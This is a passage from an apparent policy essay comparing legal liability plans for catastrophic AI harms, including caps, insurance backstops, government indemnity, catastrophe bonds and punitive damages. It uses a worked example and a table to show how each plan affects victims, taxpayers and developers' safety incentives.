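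Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two triggers, so that a measurable event would lock up the money and a court ruling would release it. That would protect the money during a lawsuit but would not speed up the lawsuit.

The bond's coupon would rise or fall with an independent index of each developer's safety. Trout and colleagues point out that investors know far less than developers do, so pricing a bond would first require a costly assessment. An AI disaster would probably also push down technology shares, so investors who held both would lose money on both at once. Some could protect themselves by betting against those shares, but others might demand a higher coupon or decline to buy the bond.

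### The same disaster under each plan

The table compares the plans using the earlier example, in which a developer with $50 billion could cause a $200 billion disaster and a $1 billion precaution would cut the chance from 2% to 1%. It assumes that fees, premiums and coupons accurately reflect the precaution. For the layered backstop, it also assumes that insurance pays $0.5 billion, five developers split the next $30 billion equally, and the law limits each developer's liability to its share, as the nuclear act does.

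| Plan | Victims receive | Taxpayers pay | The precaution saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $50 billion | Nothing | $0.5 billion |
| Trout's $200 billion cap with $2 billion of insurance | $52 billion | Nothing | $0.52 billion |
| Ball's certification, after misuse by a customer | Nothing from the developer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Layered federal backstop | $200 billion | $169.5 billion | $0.065 billion |
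| Government indemnity | $200 billion | $200 billion, apart from fees | $2 billion |
| $500 million of catastrophe bonds | $50.5 billion | Nothing | $0.505 billion |

Only the government indemnity would make the precaution worthwhile through its fees alone, and only if those fees reflected each developer's care. If the fees depended on computing power instead, the precaution would save the developer nothing. Ball's certifiers could still require it, as could insurers or the government under the other plans.

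The layered backstop would pay victims in full but greatly weaken the developer's incentive to prevent a disaster, because the developer would lose $6 billion after one instead of $50 billion. Congress could fix much of this by requiring the responsible developer to use up its own assets before the government paid. Taxpayers would then owe $125.5 billion, and the precaution would again save the developer about $0.5 billion.

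### Whether a cap is worth its cost

The strongest practical argument for a cap is that insurers will not promise to pay an unlimited amount. Capping each insurance policy solves that problem without limiting what the developer owes. Trout also argues that total liability must be limited to keep premiums affordable, because AI may bring large benefits that developers cannot charge for. But that is an argument for a subsidy, which a government could pay openly instead of leaving part of the cost with people who are injured.

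Trout also expects developers to run out of useful safety measures to buy, so that higher liability would only make them do less. That may be wrong when the best precaution is a delay. Suppose postponing a model would cost its developer $5 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The delay would reduce expected harm by $10 billion. With liability capped at $200 billion, it would reduce the developer's expected liability by $2 billion, so the developer would release the model on time. Without the cap, a developer able to pay $600 billion would reduce its expected liability by $6 billion and would wait. Doing less can also be the right result if a system's expected harm exceeds its value.

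Weil would instead increase damages while a developer can still pay. In the example, the developer expects to leave $3 billion of harm unpaid each year (2% of $150 billion). Suppose the same carelessness also causes a minor incident in 20% of years. A court could add $15 billion in punitive damages to each minor case, which would also average $3 billion a year. If the precaution halved both risks, it would then save the developer $2 billion in total, the same as it would save society.

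Trout objects that such awards would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts would also have to guess how closely a minor incident was linked to a possible catastrophe, and developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to improve safety. Judges would hesitate to impose a $15 billion penalty for a minor accident.

The faster payment that supporters of caps also promise comes mostly from strict liability and from having money ready to pay out. A cap can even slow payment, as it did for victims of the Erika oil spill.

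When lawmakers limited workers' claims, workers had more ways to protect themselves than victims of an AI-enabled attack would have. They had chosen their jobs and could ask for higher pay or leave, and their unions took part in the debate over the laws. Most of their families also gained from guaranteed payments. A family that lost electricity in an AI-enabled attack might never have used the model or received anything from its developer, and if it lived abroad, it would have had no vote on the cap.

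Like strangers harmed by AI, people living near a nuclear plant made no agreement with its owner, but the cap on their claims came with an industry pool and a commitment from Congress. A cap on AI liability with only $2 billion of guaranteed insurance would give strangers much less in return for the rights it took away.
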